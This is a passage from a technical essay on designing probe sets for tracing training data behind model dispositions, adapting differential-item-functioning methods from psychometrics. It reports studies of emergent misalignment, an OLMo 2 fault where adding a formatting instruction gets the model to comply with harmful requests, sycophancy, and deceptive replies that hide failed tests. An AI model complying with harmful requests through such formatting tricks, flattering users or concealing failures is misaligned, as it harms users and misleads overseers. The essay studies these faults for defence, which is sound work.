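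Some of the increase may come from the way they measured toxicity. They rated each prompt and answer together, and many of the prompts mention prejudices. Such a prompt makes up more of the rated text when the answer is short than when it is long and careful. The fine-tuned models' published answers are mostly a single short sentence, so their scores could rise even where the answer is harmless. Fine-tuning the same models on 100 short, correct trivia answers would show how much of the increase is due to length.

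The published examples leave little doubt that some answers did become more offensive. Vaugrante and colleagues suggest that a model can pick up distorted values from distorted facts, which would resemble emergent misalignment. But the false content may not be the only cause. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but unpopular tastes in art and music, and 5.9% of its coherent answers to the usual test questions were misaligned. Training on harmless answers that mentioned manure or stool samples gave a rate of 4.5%. Both rates are similar to the 4.0% an earlier study found after training on malicious code. The exact figures are unreliable, since switching to another judge model changed the rate for the unpopular tastes from 3.7% to 8.0% on identical answers. Still, almost any unusual training data may weaken a model's safeguards somewhat.

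If false trivia makes a model toxic, a good attribution for toxicity should give high scores to documents with false claims about capital cities and film directors. A developer might dismiss these as errors because they contain nothing offensive, and prefer a worse method that finds swearing. So it is only weak evidence that a toxicity probe set works if the highest-scoring documents look toxic.

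A shared cause also complicates the comparison of traits that Campbell and Fiske recommend. If the rankings for deception and toxicity have a correlation of 0.7, researchers would usually suspect that the two probe sets measure the same thing, perhaps a blunt tone or a short format. Another possibility is that the same documents make the model both more deceptive and more toxic, in which case two valid probe sets would produce the same correlation.

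Correcting for a neutral probe set doesn't solve this. Documents that weaken safeguards probably make friendly, honest answers less likely, so the neutral ranking could have a correlation of, say, −0.7 with each of the other two. The partial correlation between deception and toxicity is then

(0.7 − 0.7²) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.41

The correction has removed much of the agreement, although that agreement came from a real common cause.

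Comparing deceptive lists with toxic prose, as in the matrix for hostility and deception, would show whether a shared format explains the agreement. It also helps to compare both behaviours with a third that the suspected cause shouldn't affect, such as answering in French. Deception and toxicity alone are a poor pair for showing that a probe set is specific, because there is already evidence that one kind of training can increase both. If the deception ranking resembles the French ranking as closely as it does the toxicity ranking, a general weakening of safeguards can't explain the agreement, and the developer should look for a fault in the probe examples.

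## How can a single biased probe example be found?

Comparing whole probe sets can show that a ranking follows the wrong feature, but not which example is responsible. In a set of 40 deceptive answers, a single one written as a numbered list when the rest are prose can raise the scores of harmless lists without much effect on the set's reliability. Test developers have the same problem with exam questions, and they check for differential item functioning (DIF) to find it. An item has DIF if people from two groups who are equal on what the test measures have different chances of answering it correctly.

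An arithmetic test might contain a word problem about tides. Pupils who live by the sea may solve it more often than inland pupils who calculate just as well, because they already know that high tides come about twelve hours apart. The mark for this problem then depends partly on where a pupil lives.

### Why a difference in averages is not enough

Comparing the two groups' overall success rates isn't enough to show this. Suppose 80% of strong pupils and 40% of weak pupils solve an ordinary item, wherever they live. If 75 of 100 coastal pupils are strong but only 25 of 100 inland pupils are, then 70 coastal pupils and 50 inland pupils solve it. The gap of 20 percentage points reflects a real difference in arithmetic, and the item has no DIF. Psychometricians call such a gap impact. In *DIF Detection and Description*, Dorans and Holland (1992) distinguish it from DIF, which appears only when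 comparable members of the two groups are compared.

Nobody can observe ability directly, so test developers usually match pupils by their total score, or by their rest score, which leaves out the item under study. But the total may include biased items. According to *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003), the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American test developer, therefore runs a preliminary analysis, drops the items with high DIF from the matching score, and repeats the analysis with the new score.

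Even after careful matching, DIF doesn't prove that an item is unfair. Zieky gives the example of a mathematics test with many algebra questions and a few on geometry. Pupils with the same total score are well matched on algebra but perhaps not on geometry, so the geometry questions can show DIF even though nothing is wrong with them.

### The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a chance of 80% means odds of 4. The Mantel–Haenszel method sorts test takers into levels of ability, compares the two groups within each level, and combines the results into one odds ratio:

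α = Σ (aₖ · dₖ / nₖ) / Σ (bₖ · cₖ / nₖ)

- aₖ and bₖ are the numbers of people in the first group at level k who answer correctly and incorrectly.
- cₖ and dₖ are the same numbers for the second group.
- nₖ is the number of people at level k in both groups together.
- Σ means adding up over all the levels.

An α of 1 means that matched members of the two groups do equally well on average. ETS converts α to its delta scale with Δ = −2.35 · ln α, and sorts items by the size of Δ, ignoring the sign. Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026), in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, translate the two cut-offs into odds ratios and probabilities:

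| Size of Δ | Odds ratio | If one group's chance is 50%, the other's is | DIF from this point on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.53 | 39.5% | Moderate |
| 1.5 | 1.89 | 34.6% | Large |

Sample size also matters, because an item enters the top category only if the magnitude of its Δ is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1.

### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

The Mantel–Haenszel ratio can miss DIF that changes direction. Suppose 10 of 20 coastal pupils and 5 of 20 inland pupils solve an item at the lower ability level, and 10 of 20 coastal and 15 of 20 inland pupils solve it at the higher level. The odds ratios are 3 and 1/3, and the combined α is exactly 1.

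Logistic regression can detect this. With p as the chance of a correct answer, θ as the matching score and G as 0 for one group and 1 for the other, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁·θ + β₂·G + β₃·θ·G

If β₃ is zero and β₂ is not, the item has uniform DIF, meaning that the odds ratio between the groups is the same at every level of ability. If β₃ is not zero, the DIF is non-uniform. The advantage may then switch from one group to the other, as in the tide example above. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) points out that it may instead only grow or shrink within the range of ability that matters.

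### Can language models be the test takers?

Differential item functioning (DIF) is a single item's failure to meet a more general condition called measurement invariance. Under William Meredith's 1993 definition, a test is invariant if people at the same level of the construct have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, use this condition to criticise researchers who give language models personality and intelligence tests made for people. On one standard personality questionnaire, people's average trait scores range from 2.89 to 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreeing with some statements raises a trait score, and agreeing with others lowers it. If there are equally many of each, a model that answers "agree" to everything gets 4 on half the statements and 2 on the rest, and its average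 of 3 is within the human range. So equal averages don't show that a test measures the same thing in two groups, just as unequal averages don't show that an item is biased. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to check whether each item has the same relation to the trait in models as in people.

They also warn against assuming invariance between models. The general-knowledge benchmark MMLU has 1,763 questions in its law category and 303 in chemistry, so fine-tuning a model on law would raise its average without making it more intelligent in general. Similarly, a probe set that works well on one model may need rechecking on another.

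Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) have already run a DIF analysis with models as the test takers in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. They used the results of 81 models on 398 prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and matched the models on their estimated tendency to refuse. Models available only through their developers' services scored much higher on average than openly downloadable ones (0.776 compared with 0.507), but no prompt showed significant DIF between the two groups.

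A comparison of 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models flagged 13 prompts. When Stewart and colleagues matched the models on separate scores for direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text, only one prompt was still flagged. This resembles Zieky's algebra test. Whether a model reproduces a copyrighted text probably depends mostly on what it has memorised, so an overall score doesn't match models well on this. The narrower scores aren't clearly better, though, because matching on them can hide real differences between the developers, and Stewart and colleagues don't conclude that such differences are absent.

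### Models trained with and without lists

Stewart and colleagues grouped models by developer. To check a probe example for a surface confound, a developer could instead group models by a harmless feature of their training data. The experiment below makes this change and uses invented numbers.

The probe example pairs a question with an insulting reply in the form of a numbered list. The developer fine-tunes 80 copies of a chat model on different amounts of hostile text. Half of the copies also learn from harmless numbered lists, and the other half learn from the same content written as prose. A copy shows the behaviour on this example if it assigns the insulting list a higher probability than a polite reply in prose. The developer matches the copies by how often they show hostility on the other probe examples:

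| Hostility on the other examples | Trained on lists | Trained on prose |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 10 of 20 show the behaviour | 5 of 20 |
| Higher | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio is

α = (10·15/40 + 16·10/40) / (10·5/40 + 4·10/40) = 7.75 / 2.25 = 3.44

On the delta scale this is 2.91 in absolute value, almost twice the cut-off for a large effect. The odds ratios at the two levels are 3 and 4, so the DIF is roughly uniform.

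However, the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 1.16 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 5.2. The item just misses the top ETS category because its Δ isn't significantly greater than 1. It would qualify with twice as many models and the same proportions.

Matching matters here because a harmless format can affect the disposition itself. He et al. found that training on lists made a model comply with more harmful requests. If lists also made models more hostile in general, the copies trained on lists would show more hostility on all the probe examples, and the matching score would account for this. The odds ratio of 3.44 shows only that lists affect this example more than the rest. An attribution based on this example would then tend to give harmless lists high influence scores.

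### Training documents as test takers

Training 80 models to check a probe set takes a lot of compute. The developer can get similar information from influence scores by treating the training documents as the test takers. This second adaptation is only a proposal, and it departs further from the original psychometric method than the first.

Influence scores vary continuously, so an ordinary linear regression replaces the logistic one. For probe example j, the developer fits

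influence of z on example j = b₀ + b₁ · R(z) + b₂ · F(z) + error

- R(z) is the mean influence of document z on all the other probe examples, and corresponds to the rest score.
- F(z) is 1 if the document has the surface feature, here a list format, and 0 if it doesn't.

If b₂ is clearly different from zero, lists influence this example more, or less, than expected from their influence on the other examples, and the developer should review the example. Adding a term b₃ · R(z) · F(z) tests for non-uniform DIF. The regression uses the same table of scores as the split-half correlation, so it needs no new gradients or training runs. Before fitting it, the developer should standardise the scores for each probe example. Otherwise, an example with very large gradients will dominate R(z) for all the others.

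A model with four probe examples and no noise shows how the method behaves. Each document has a hostility h and is either a list or prose. Its influence on an unbiased example is h. On an example that favours lists, its influence is h for prose and h + 2 for a list. The table gives b₂ for each kind of example:

| Examples that favour lists | b₂ for each of those | b₂ for each unbiased example |
|---|---|---|
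| 1 of 4 | 2.00 | −0.67 |
| 2 of 4 | 1.33 | −1.33 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.67 | −2.00 |
| 4 of 4 | 0.00 | – |

The method works when one probe example is biased. The other three examples get small coefficients of the opposite sign because their matching score includes the biased example. These coefficients drop to zero if the developer removes the biased example from the score and repeats the regressions, as ETS does with suspicious items.

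When three of the four examples are biased, the unbiased one has the largest coefficient. Removing it from the matching score reduces the coefficients of the three biased examples to zero, so the unbiased one looks like the only faulty one. When all four examples favour lists, the developer finds no biased example.

Real matching scores also contain noise, which can produce a false alarm. Suppose that lists in the training data really are 1 unit more hostile than prose on average, and that R(z) has a reliability of 0.8 within each format. The regression then corrects for only 80% of the difference in hostility, and b₂ comes out at 0.2 even for an unbiased example. With thousands of documents, an error of that size would be highly significant. A developer should therefore look at the size of b₂ as well as its significance. The ETS cut-offs apply to odds ratios, so they don't help here. A more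 practical measure is how many documents enter or leave the top of the ranking when the developer drops the probe example.

### When the matching score has the same confound

More data doesn't solve the problem of three or four biased examples. Wallin and Huang show why with a test of five items. The first three are unbiased, while the fourth and fifth favour one group by 0.6 and 0.8 on the log-odds scale. Now suppose that the researchers wrongly assume that the fifth item is unbiased and use it as an anchor, an item that fixes the common scale for the two groups:

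| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Extra ability credited to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True advantage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Estimate with item 5 as anchor | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

Both rows predict exactly the same answers from both groups, so no statistical test on the answers can distinguish them. Choosing between them requires an assumption. A common one is that most items are unbiased, which amounts to choosing the scale on which the median DIF is zero. This gives the right answer here because three of the five items are unbiased, but it would give the wrong one for a probe set of hostile lists.

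The quality of automatically chosen anchors also depends on how common DIF is. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tests this with simulated data in which some safety prompts behave differently across languages. In its realistic scenario, the statistic used to select 40 anchors separated affected from unaffected prompts well, however common DIF was. But the share of affected prompts among the anchors still rose as DIF became more common, because there were fewer unaffected prompts to choose from.

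If all the probe examples might share a confound, the developer needs an anchor from outside the probe set. If the test takers are models, the anchor could be people's ratings of how hostile each model is in ordinary conversations. If they are documents, it could be each document's mean influence on hostile replies that a different author wrote as prose. In the model with four biased examples, such an anchor would equal h, and every example would correctly get a b₂ of 2.

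An outside anchor can have its own confounds. If the prose replies are all about politics, documents about politics will look more hostile than they are. Convergent and discriminant evidence for the anchor makes this less likely, but the regression can't detect it.

The developer also has to think of a feature before testing for it. Psychometricians sometimes use mixture models, which infer unrecorded groups from the pattern of answers. A mixture model applied to influence scores might separate two kinds of document that affect the probe examples differently. Someone would still have to read the documents to find out how the two kinds differ, and Wallin and Huang stress that such groups can't be interpreted from the answers alone.

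### Chance and models with a common origin

A developer who checks 44 probe examples for five surface features runs 220 tests. Even if no example is biased, about 11 of those tests will be significant at the 5% level. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a report from the American testing organisation ACT, notes that when only about 5% of items are flagged, many of the flags may be false alarms.

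The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. The example with the insulting list has a p-value of 0.02, which looks significant on its own but is far above the threshold of 0.001 for 44 tests. Stewart and colleagues simulated 5,000 sets of answers without DIF, recorded the largest statistic in each set, and flagged only prompts whose statistic exceeded 95% of these maximums. A less strict approach limits the expected share of false alarms among the flags. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, limited this share to 5% when they tested about 100 models on translated versions of two benchmarks. They traced the benchmarks' instability across languages to specific items that shifted in translation, not to a language-wide effect.

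These corrections assume that the test takers are independent, which models often are not. Stewart and colleagues note that one developer's models share much of their training, which may have inflated the number of flags. The 80 invented copies would have the same problem if groups of ten learned from the same fine-tuning documents, because the answers within each group would be alike for reasons unrelated to lists. With a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the usual correction for clustered samples divides the sample size by 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. The 80 copies are then equivalent to about 22 independent ones, and the odds ratio of 3.44 is no longer significant. Several different collections of lists would therefore help more than many training runs on the same collection. Training documents can also be related, for instance when a dataset contains near-duplicates.

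Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested five benchmarks for differential item functioning (DIF) between model families such as Qwen and Llama. To check whether the DIF repeated, they split the models into two halves, keeping all the models uploaded by one person or organisation in the same half. Among the 20% of items with the most DIF in one half, between 31.5% and 38.5% were also in the top 20% in the other half. That is more than the 20% expected by chance, but a developer using only one half would have picked many items whose DIF didn't repeat.

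They then scored the models on only the half of the items with the least DIF. The overall rankings hardly changed. On four of the five benchmarks, however, 31% to 47% of the pairs of models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other swapped places. Far fewer did so when the models were scored on random halves of the items. Removing biased probe examples could likewise leave a ranking of documents mostly intact but change the order of those with similar scores.

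### When a flagged example belongs in the set

Finding the cause of DIF is often harder than detecting it. Zheng and Yang paired 250 items that repeatedly showed high DIF with similar items that didn't, and had two language models label the items' content without being told which set each item came from. None of the ten content features they tested, such as whether an item involves space or time, reliably distinguished the two sets.

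Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, suggest one reason for such confusing results. They collected 42,180 English and mathematics items for American pupils in grades 3 to 11 and trained language models to predict each item's DIF from its text. The models predicted DIF for eight pairs of groups, such as girls and boys or English learners and other pupils, and explained 4% to 32% of its variation. Maeda and Lu then identified the words that contributed most to the predictions.

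A few were odd, such as first names that tended to favour white pupils, but many were ordinary subject words that reflected what the tests were meant to cover. "Summarize", for example, favoured girls and tended to appear in writing tasks. Maeda and Lu suspect that girls write better than boys with the same total score. Boys would then do better on the other items, but the writing tasks are flagged because there are fewer of them. The words are only correlated with DIF, so deleting "summarize" from a writing task might not change anything.

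The same could happen to a probe set for deception with nine flattering replies and one that hides a failed software test. Documents about software would influence that reply more than their influence on the other nine predicts, so the regression would flag it. If the developer deleted it, only flattery would remain. Whether "software" is a surface confound depends on what the developer wants to trace. Similarly, Zieky considers a breast cancer question fair in a nursing licensing exam, even if women find it easier than men with the same overall score.

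To decide, the developer can rewrite the reply so that it hides a failed safety inspection instead. If documents about concealment still influence the new version more than the flattering replies, the example covers a part of deception that the others miss. In such cases, ETS lets its staff use an item with large DIF only if the test can't do without it, and they must record the reason and get a second reviewer to agree.

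## How can a probe set be built to target one disposition?

A developer who writes a new probe set can rule out many confounds before computing any influence scores. Xiao and Aranguri's study for Goodfire is a useful example because it traced a fault that arose by accident in the ordinary training of OLMo 2 7B, an open model.

### A fault that needs a formatting instruction

Late in its training, OLMo 2 went through preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, to make the model favour the preferred kind. Before this stage, the model refused certain harmful requests. Afterwards, it still refused them when they came alone, but often complied when the user added an instruction about format, such as a word limit. For one request, adding a word limit raised compliance from 0% to 95%. The fault is worse in the larger OLMo 2 32B.

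To build their probe set, Xiao and Aranguri had another language model write 8,000 harmful requests in 20 categories, each with 20 subcategories. They varied the length, tone and severity of the requests and added one to three of 12 handwritten formatting instructions to each. The versions of OLMo from before and after preference training each answered every request 100 times with the instructions and 100 times without. A judge model scored the answers for harm, and the researchers kept only the requests that met four conditions:

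| Version of the model | Formatting instruction | Harm score | What the condition rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | No | Zero | Requests the model already complied with |
| Before preference training | Yes | Zero | A weakness to formatting instructions that the model already had |
| After preference training | No | Zero | A general loss of refusals |
| After preference training | Yes | Above zero | Requests the model still refuses |

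Only 150 requests passed, fewer than 2%. With the last condition alone, the set would also have included requests that both versions comply with, and preference training can't explain that compliance.

The researchers used these requests to compute their vector, the average activation difference between the new harmful answers and the earlier refusals. They then ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference between each pair's preferred and rejected answers matched this vector.

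The four conditions restrict the prompts, but the vector still contrasts compliance with refusal, so it could represent a willingness to comply with anything. To check, Xiao and Aranguri added it to the earlier model's activations. Compliance rose substantially on harmful requests with a formatting instruction and hardly changed on the same requests without one. This is good evidence that the vector is specific to the fault. However, if a formatting instruction already weakens refusals slightly, as it might, a general compliance vector would also raise compliance mainly on those requests. Adding the vector on requests that weaken refusals in another way, such as through a fictional setting, would help distinguish these explanations.

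### Removing and swapping training pairs

The test prompts were 120 harmful requests with formatting instructions from real conversations, so they came from a different source than the probe examples. Xiao and Aranguri changed the 378,000 training pairs in several ways and repeated the preference training:

| Change to the training pairs | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
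| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with an answer from four particular source models | 84% |

Swapping removes a cause and also trains the model on thousands of new examples of refusals. It slightly lowered the model's mathematics score, and both removing and swapping made the model a little more likely to refuse harmless requests.

With 30,000 pairs removed, the vector did better than a judge model's toxicity ratings and LESS, which used the same 150 prompts, but it did worse than both with the smallest number removed. The researchers had also used the 120 test prompts to choose which of eleven layers the vector steered best at. This probably changed the results little, but choosing the layer with a separate set of prompts would have removed the doubt.

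The method may not work as well on other behaviours. The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* found that, for most of the behaviours tested, removing the data chosen by variants of the method was no better than removing data at random. However, Ai2 (2026), the institute that develops the OLMo models, reports that Goodfire again traced part of a similar fault in OLMo 3 to pairs whose preferred answer complied with a harmful request.

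### Averaging or taking the best match

Twenty language models had written the answers in OLMo 2's training pairs. To find the worst sources, Xiao and Aranguri ranked the pairs in four ways: by the averaged vector, by each pair's closest match to any single probe example, and twice with a judge model. For each ranking, they calculated what share of each model's preferred answers appeared in the top 3,000 pairs, and picked the four models with the highest shares. Each ranking led to a different set. Removing the set chosen with the closest-match ranking reduced the harmful behaviour most.

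An invented example shows why the best match can find something that the average misses. Suppose 135 of the 150 probe examples reflect one cause and 15 reflect another, and the two causes correspond to perpendicular directions. The average is then (0.9, 0.1), and three training pairs have these cosine similarities:

| Training pair | With the average | With the closest probe example |
|---|---|---|
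| Matches the common cause exactly | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Matches the rare cause exactly | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Matches the common cause weakly | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Averaging ranks a weak match for the common cause above a perfect match for the rare one.

Scoring by the best match is more sensitive to noise than scoring by the average. If a training pair is unrelated to the behaviour, its similarities to the 150 examples might vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their average would then be close to zero, but the largest would typically be about 0.26. A compromise is to group similar probe examples, average the similarities within each group, and score each training pair by its highest group average.

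The OLMo 2 result is only weak evidence for the best match, because the four sets of source models may have contributed different amounts of data. If all 20 models had written equally many answers, at least one of any given four would appear in about 37% of the pairs, or 139,000. Filtering out a set whose models wrote more than their share would remove more pairs, and might reduce the behaviour for that reason. Comparing each set with a random removal of the same size would show whether the amount of data removed explains the result.

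### Defining "telling users what they want to hear"

Xiao and Aranguri could define the behaviour they studied by comparing two versions of a model, but most dispositions have no such convenient definition. The rest of this section builds a probe set for one of these, sycophancy, which is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The steps come from attribution, benchmark design and psychometrics, but the procedure as a whole has no published precedent.

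The first step is to write down which behaviours count as the disposition. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, but they disagreed considerably about which behaviours are sycophantic. Benchmarks that measure different behaviours can also rank the same model very differently. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark that measures whether models give in to factual objections, but as the least sycophantic on one that measures responses to requests for personal advice.

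The developer also needs to write down what doesn't count as the disposition. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, call an answer sycophantic only if it meets three conditions: the user has expressed or implied a belief, preference or self-image; the answer shifts towards it; and the shift makes the answer less truthful, less critical or less complete. Warmth, empathy and agreement with a user who is right don't qualify by themselves. Neither does a change of mind in response to new evidence.

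The last exclusion is hard to apply because a user's objection can be evidence, as *BASIL* (2025) points out. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and users argue for B three times as often when B is right as when A is. After a user argues for B, the odds of A to B are 60 to 120, so B now has a probability of 67% and the model should switch. If the model had started at 95% for A, the odds would be 95 to 15, so A would still have a probability of 86% and switching to B would be sycophantic.

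The developer can avoid most such cases by using only questions that the model answers correctly when the user expresses no view. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) apply this filter in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. The filter also prevents them from mistaking ignorance for sycophancy.

### Listing situations and sampling across them

Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours into eight forms. The table gives an example of each form and, in brackets, the number of papers that cover it.

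| What the model responds to | Open form | Subtle form |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that can be checked | Gives up a correct answer when the user objects (44) | Builds on a false premise without correcting it (11) |
| An opinion or preference | Endorses the user's political view (30) | Leaves out the arguments against it (16) |
| The user's ability or character | Praises a weak essay (12) | Judges the essay by a lower standard (1) |
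| The user's feelings | Calls the user's anger justified, whether or not it is (11) | Avoids bad news to spare the user (5) |

If a developer chose probe examples in proportion to how often each form of sycophancy appears in this literature, most would be factual disputes and almost none would involve lowered standards. The experts reliably recognised flattery as sycophantic, but not the subtle forms in the last two rows. A developer can reasonably leave these subtle forms out of the probe set, provided the definition explicitly excludes them.

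The next step is to list subjects and formats. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) documents models that generalise wrongly from a wide variety of features in their training data, so a form of sycophancy may appear with one kind of prompt and not another. Eight forms of sycophancy, five subjects (such as medicine and cookery) and four formats (such as a single sentence and a list) give 160 combinations. A probe set with one example of each combination is better than a set with 160 examples of the same combination.

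The developer should write several candidates for each combination, since later checks will remove some. If 120 of the 160 examples that remain are factual disputes, factual disputes get three quarters of the weight in a plain average. Averaging within each form first, and then across the eight forms, gives each form equal weight.

### Writing matched contrasts

Suppose a user asks how many bones an adult has and adds, "I'm sure it's 212." The usual answer is 206. The natural readout is the margin

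m = log p("212") − log p("206")

A document can raise this margin without making the model more sycophantic, for instance by teaching it that adults have 212 bones or that it should repeat numbers from the question. To cancel both effects, the developer can write a second prompt in which the user has no opinion but mentions that a stranger online was sure it's 212. The readout becomes

φ = m(the user is sure) − m(a stranger was sure)

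The table shows invented influences of three documents:

| What the document teaches | On m when the user is sure | On m when a stranger was sure | On φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults have 212 bones | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeat numbers from the question | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Agree with the person asking | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The document about repeating numbers would rank highest with the first prompt alone, but the contrast leaves only the document that teaches agreement with the user.

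It is easy to build a pair of probes that differ in more than the intended feature. SycEval, a sycophancy benchmark, compares objections raised before the model answers with objections raised afterwards. It found more sycophancy with the early objections on mathematics questions and attributed the gap to timing. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) noticed that the early objections always include an alternative answer, while the milder late ones include only the claim that the model is wrong. They added the missing version, a late objection that includes an alternative answer.

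Naming an answer in the objection raised the share of replies that agreed with the user by 14 to 49 percentage points in the five tested combinations of model and task. When both objections named an answer, three of the five combinations showed less agreement with the early objection than with the other one, the reverse of the published result. In the benchmark's own setup, the effect of naming nearly disappeared with the stronger objections, which name an answer in both versions.

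Even the position of an instruction can change a model's behaviour. Gupta and colleagues moved SycEval's request for a concise response from the objection to the original question, without rewording it. Llama-3.1-8B then gave in to the objection 5.1 percentage points less often, while Qwen3-4B's behaviour did not change. Both sides of a contrast should therefore have the same instructions in the same places.

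For open-ended advice, the developer has to decide what to compare a sycophantic answer with. The experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) used sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots with identical instructions on tone, format and style. The neutral version is the better contrast for a probe set, because subtracting challenging answers would give high scores to documents that make a model less argumentative as well as to those that make it more sycophantic.

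A probe set for flattery also needs examples that only look like flattery. Vennemeyer and colleagues included neutral phrases worded like praise, such as "perfectly adequate", so that enthusiastic-sounding words alone wouldn't identify flattery.

Developers can also contrast whole probe sets. Matlin and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of benchmarks in a two-by-two design to separate the training data behind OLMo 3's social reasoning from the data behind its scientific and technical reasoning. Scores for single documents were too noisy, so the researchers summed the scores over 576 combinations of topic and format.

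### Choosing the readout and collecting answers

The margin works for questions with short answers. For open-ended answers, the developer can weight the answers' log-probabilities by a judge's centred scores. The two kinds of readout have different scales, so the developer should standardise the influence scores for each probe example before averaging them.

Opinions and personal conflicts often have no correct answer to use as a contrast, so one substitute is how people respond. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This comparison helps in deciding how much affirmation is too much. Using the human replies themselves as contrasts would be riskier, because the attribution could then trace the difference between human and machine prose.

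It is usually better to take both sides from the model under study. Its sycophantic and candid answers to the same question share its vocabulary and style, and the readout then concerns answers the model actually gives. The developer has to sample repeatedly to get them. If 5% of a model's answers are sycophantic, 20 samples will contain none in 36% of cases, but 100 samples will almost always contain at least one. Gupta and colleagues sampled 20 answers for each question because taking only the most likely answer would hide the behaviour completely.

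Some forms will be too rare even for this. The developer can then write the answers or take them from another model, but should mark these examples and check whether the ranking changes without them.

### Checking the judge

If a judge model scores warmth as sycophancy, every readout that uses its scores will contain the same error. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticise the field for not examining whether people perceive the answers it measures as sycophantic.

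Gupta and colleagues did compare their judge with people, though their judge had the simpler task of grading answers as correct or incorrect. Four annotators labelled 48 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. Agreement was measured with κ, which is 0 if two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. The judge had a κ of 0.70 with the majority of the annotators, while pairs of annotators had an average κ of 0.63. A developer should choose the answers for this check from every form and format in the probe set, since a judge that does well on factual disputes may do badly on flattery.

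Obvious cases are a poor test of what a judge is detecting. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate 838 conversations with a chatbot that either flattered and agreed with users or challenged them. All three separated the two kinds very clearly, by 4.5 to 5.1 standard deviations, but a judge that detected only disagreement might have done almost as well.

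In the same project, people who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic also tended to rate it as more empathetic, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.24 in two studies. The developer should therefore test the judge on some answers that are warm but not sycophantic and others that are sycophantic but not warm. "I can see how hurt you are, but reading her messages was wrong" is warm and candid. "You had every right to read her messages" is curt and, if the user is hoping for approval, sycophantic. If the judge gives the first answer a higher sycophancy score, the developer should rewrite the judge's instructions.

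### Weights, held-out families and a fixed set

Before computing any influence scores, the developer can check whether a few examples dominate the average. If gₖ is the length of example k's gradient, survey statistics offers a simple measure, the effective number of examples:

(g₁ + … + gₘ)² / (g₁² + … + gₘ²)

If 160 probe examples have gradients of equal length, the effective number of examples is 160. If one gradient is 100 times as long as each of the others, the effective number falls to 6.6. Standardising the scores corrects this imbalance. Screening for differential item functioning (DIF) can then show which examples are affected by a feature such as a list format.

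The developer should also set aside whole families of probe examples for later tests, such as every example about medicine or every example by one author. Setting aside a random fifth of the set isn't enough, because examples very similar to the held-out ones would remain in the probe set. Xiao and Aranguri's test prompts came from real users, which makes them a good held-out family in one respect, but they had the same pattern of request and instruction as the probe examples, and the same judge scored both.

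Holding out one entire form, such as praise for weak work, tests whether the ranking from the other seven forms predicts which documents increase flattery in that form. If it doesn't, the probe examples may be poor, or different forms of flattery may have different causes. The developer should therefore also hold out some subjects within every form.

The developer should then fix the set before looking at the ranking. Otherwise, someone who expects sycophancy to come from customer-service dialogues might keep replacing probe examples until such dialogues reach the top. The developer should also fix the readout, the weights, the held-out families and the size of any planned removal. The developer can still make changes later, but the report should then give the results for both versions.

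### What strict filtering and averaging cost

Each filter narrows the behaviour that the probe set represents. Xiao and Aranguri's 150 prompts capture only an extreme form of the fault, in which the earlier model never complied. Their conditions would have excluded a request on which preference training raised compliance from 5% to 60%, although it might have been just as useful for finding the data responsible.

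When a few examples are selected from a large pool, some are selected because of scoring errors. Suppose a request meets the fourth condition if any of its 100 answers gets a non-zero score, and the judge wrongly gives a non-zero score to one in 10,000 harmless answers. About 77 of 8,000 requests would then pass all four conditions by mistake. Generating and scoring new answers to the selected requests would remove most of these.

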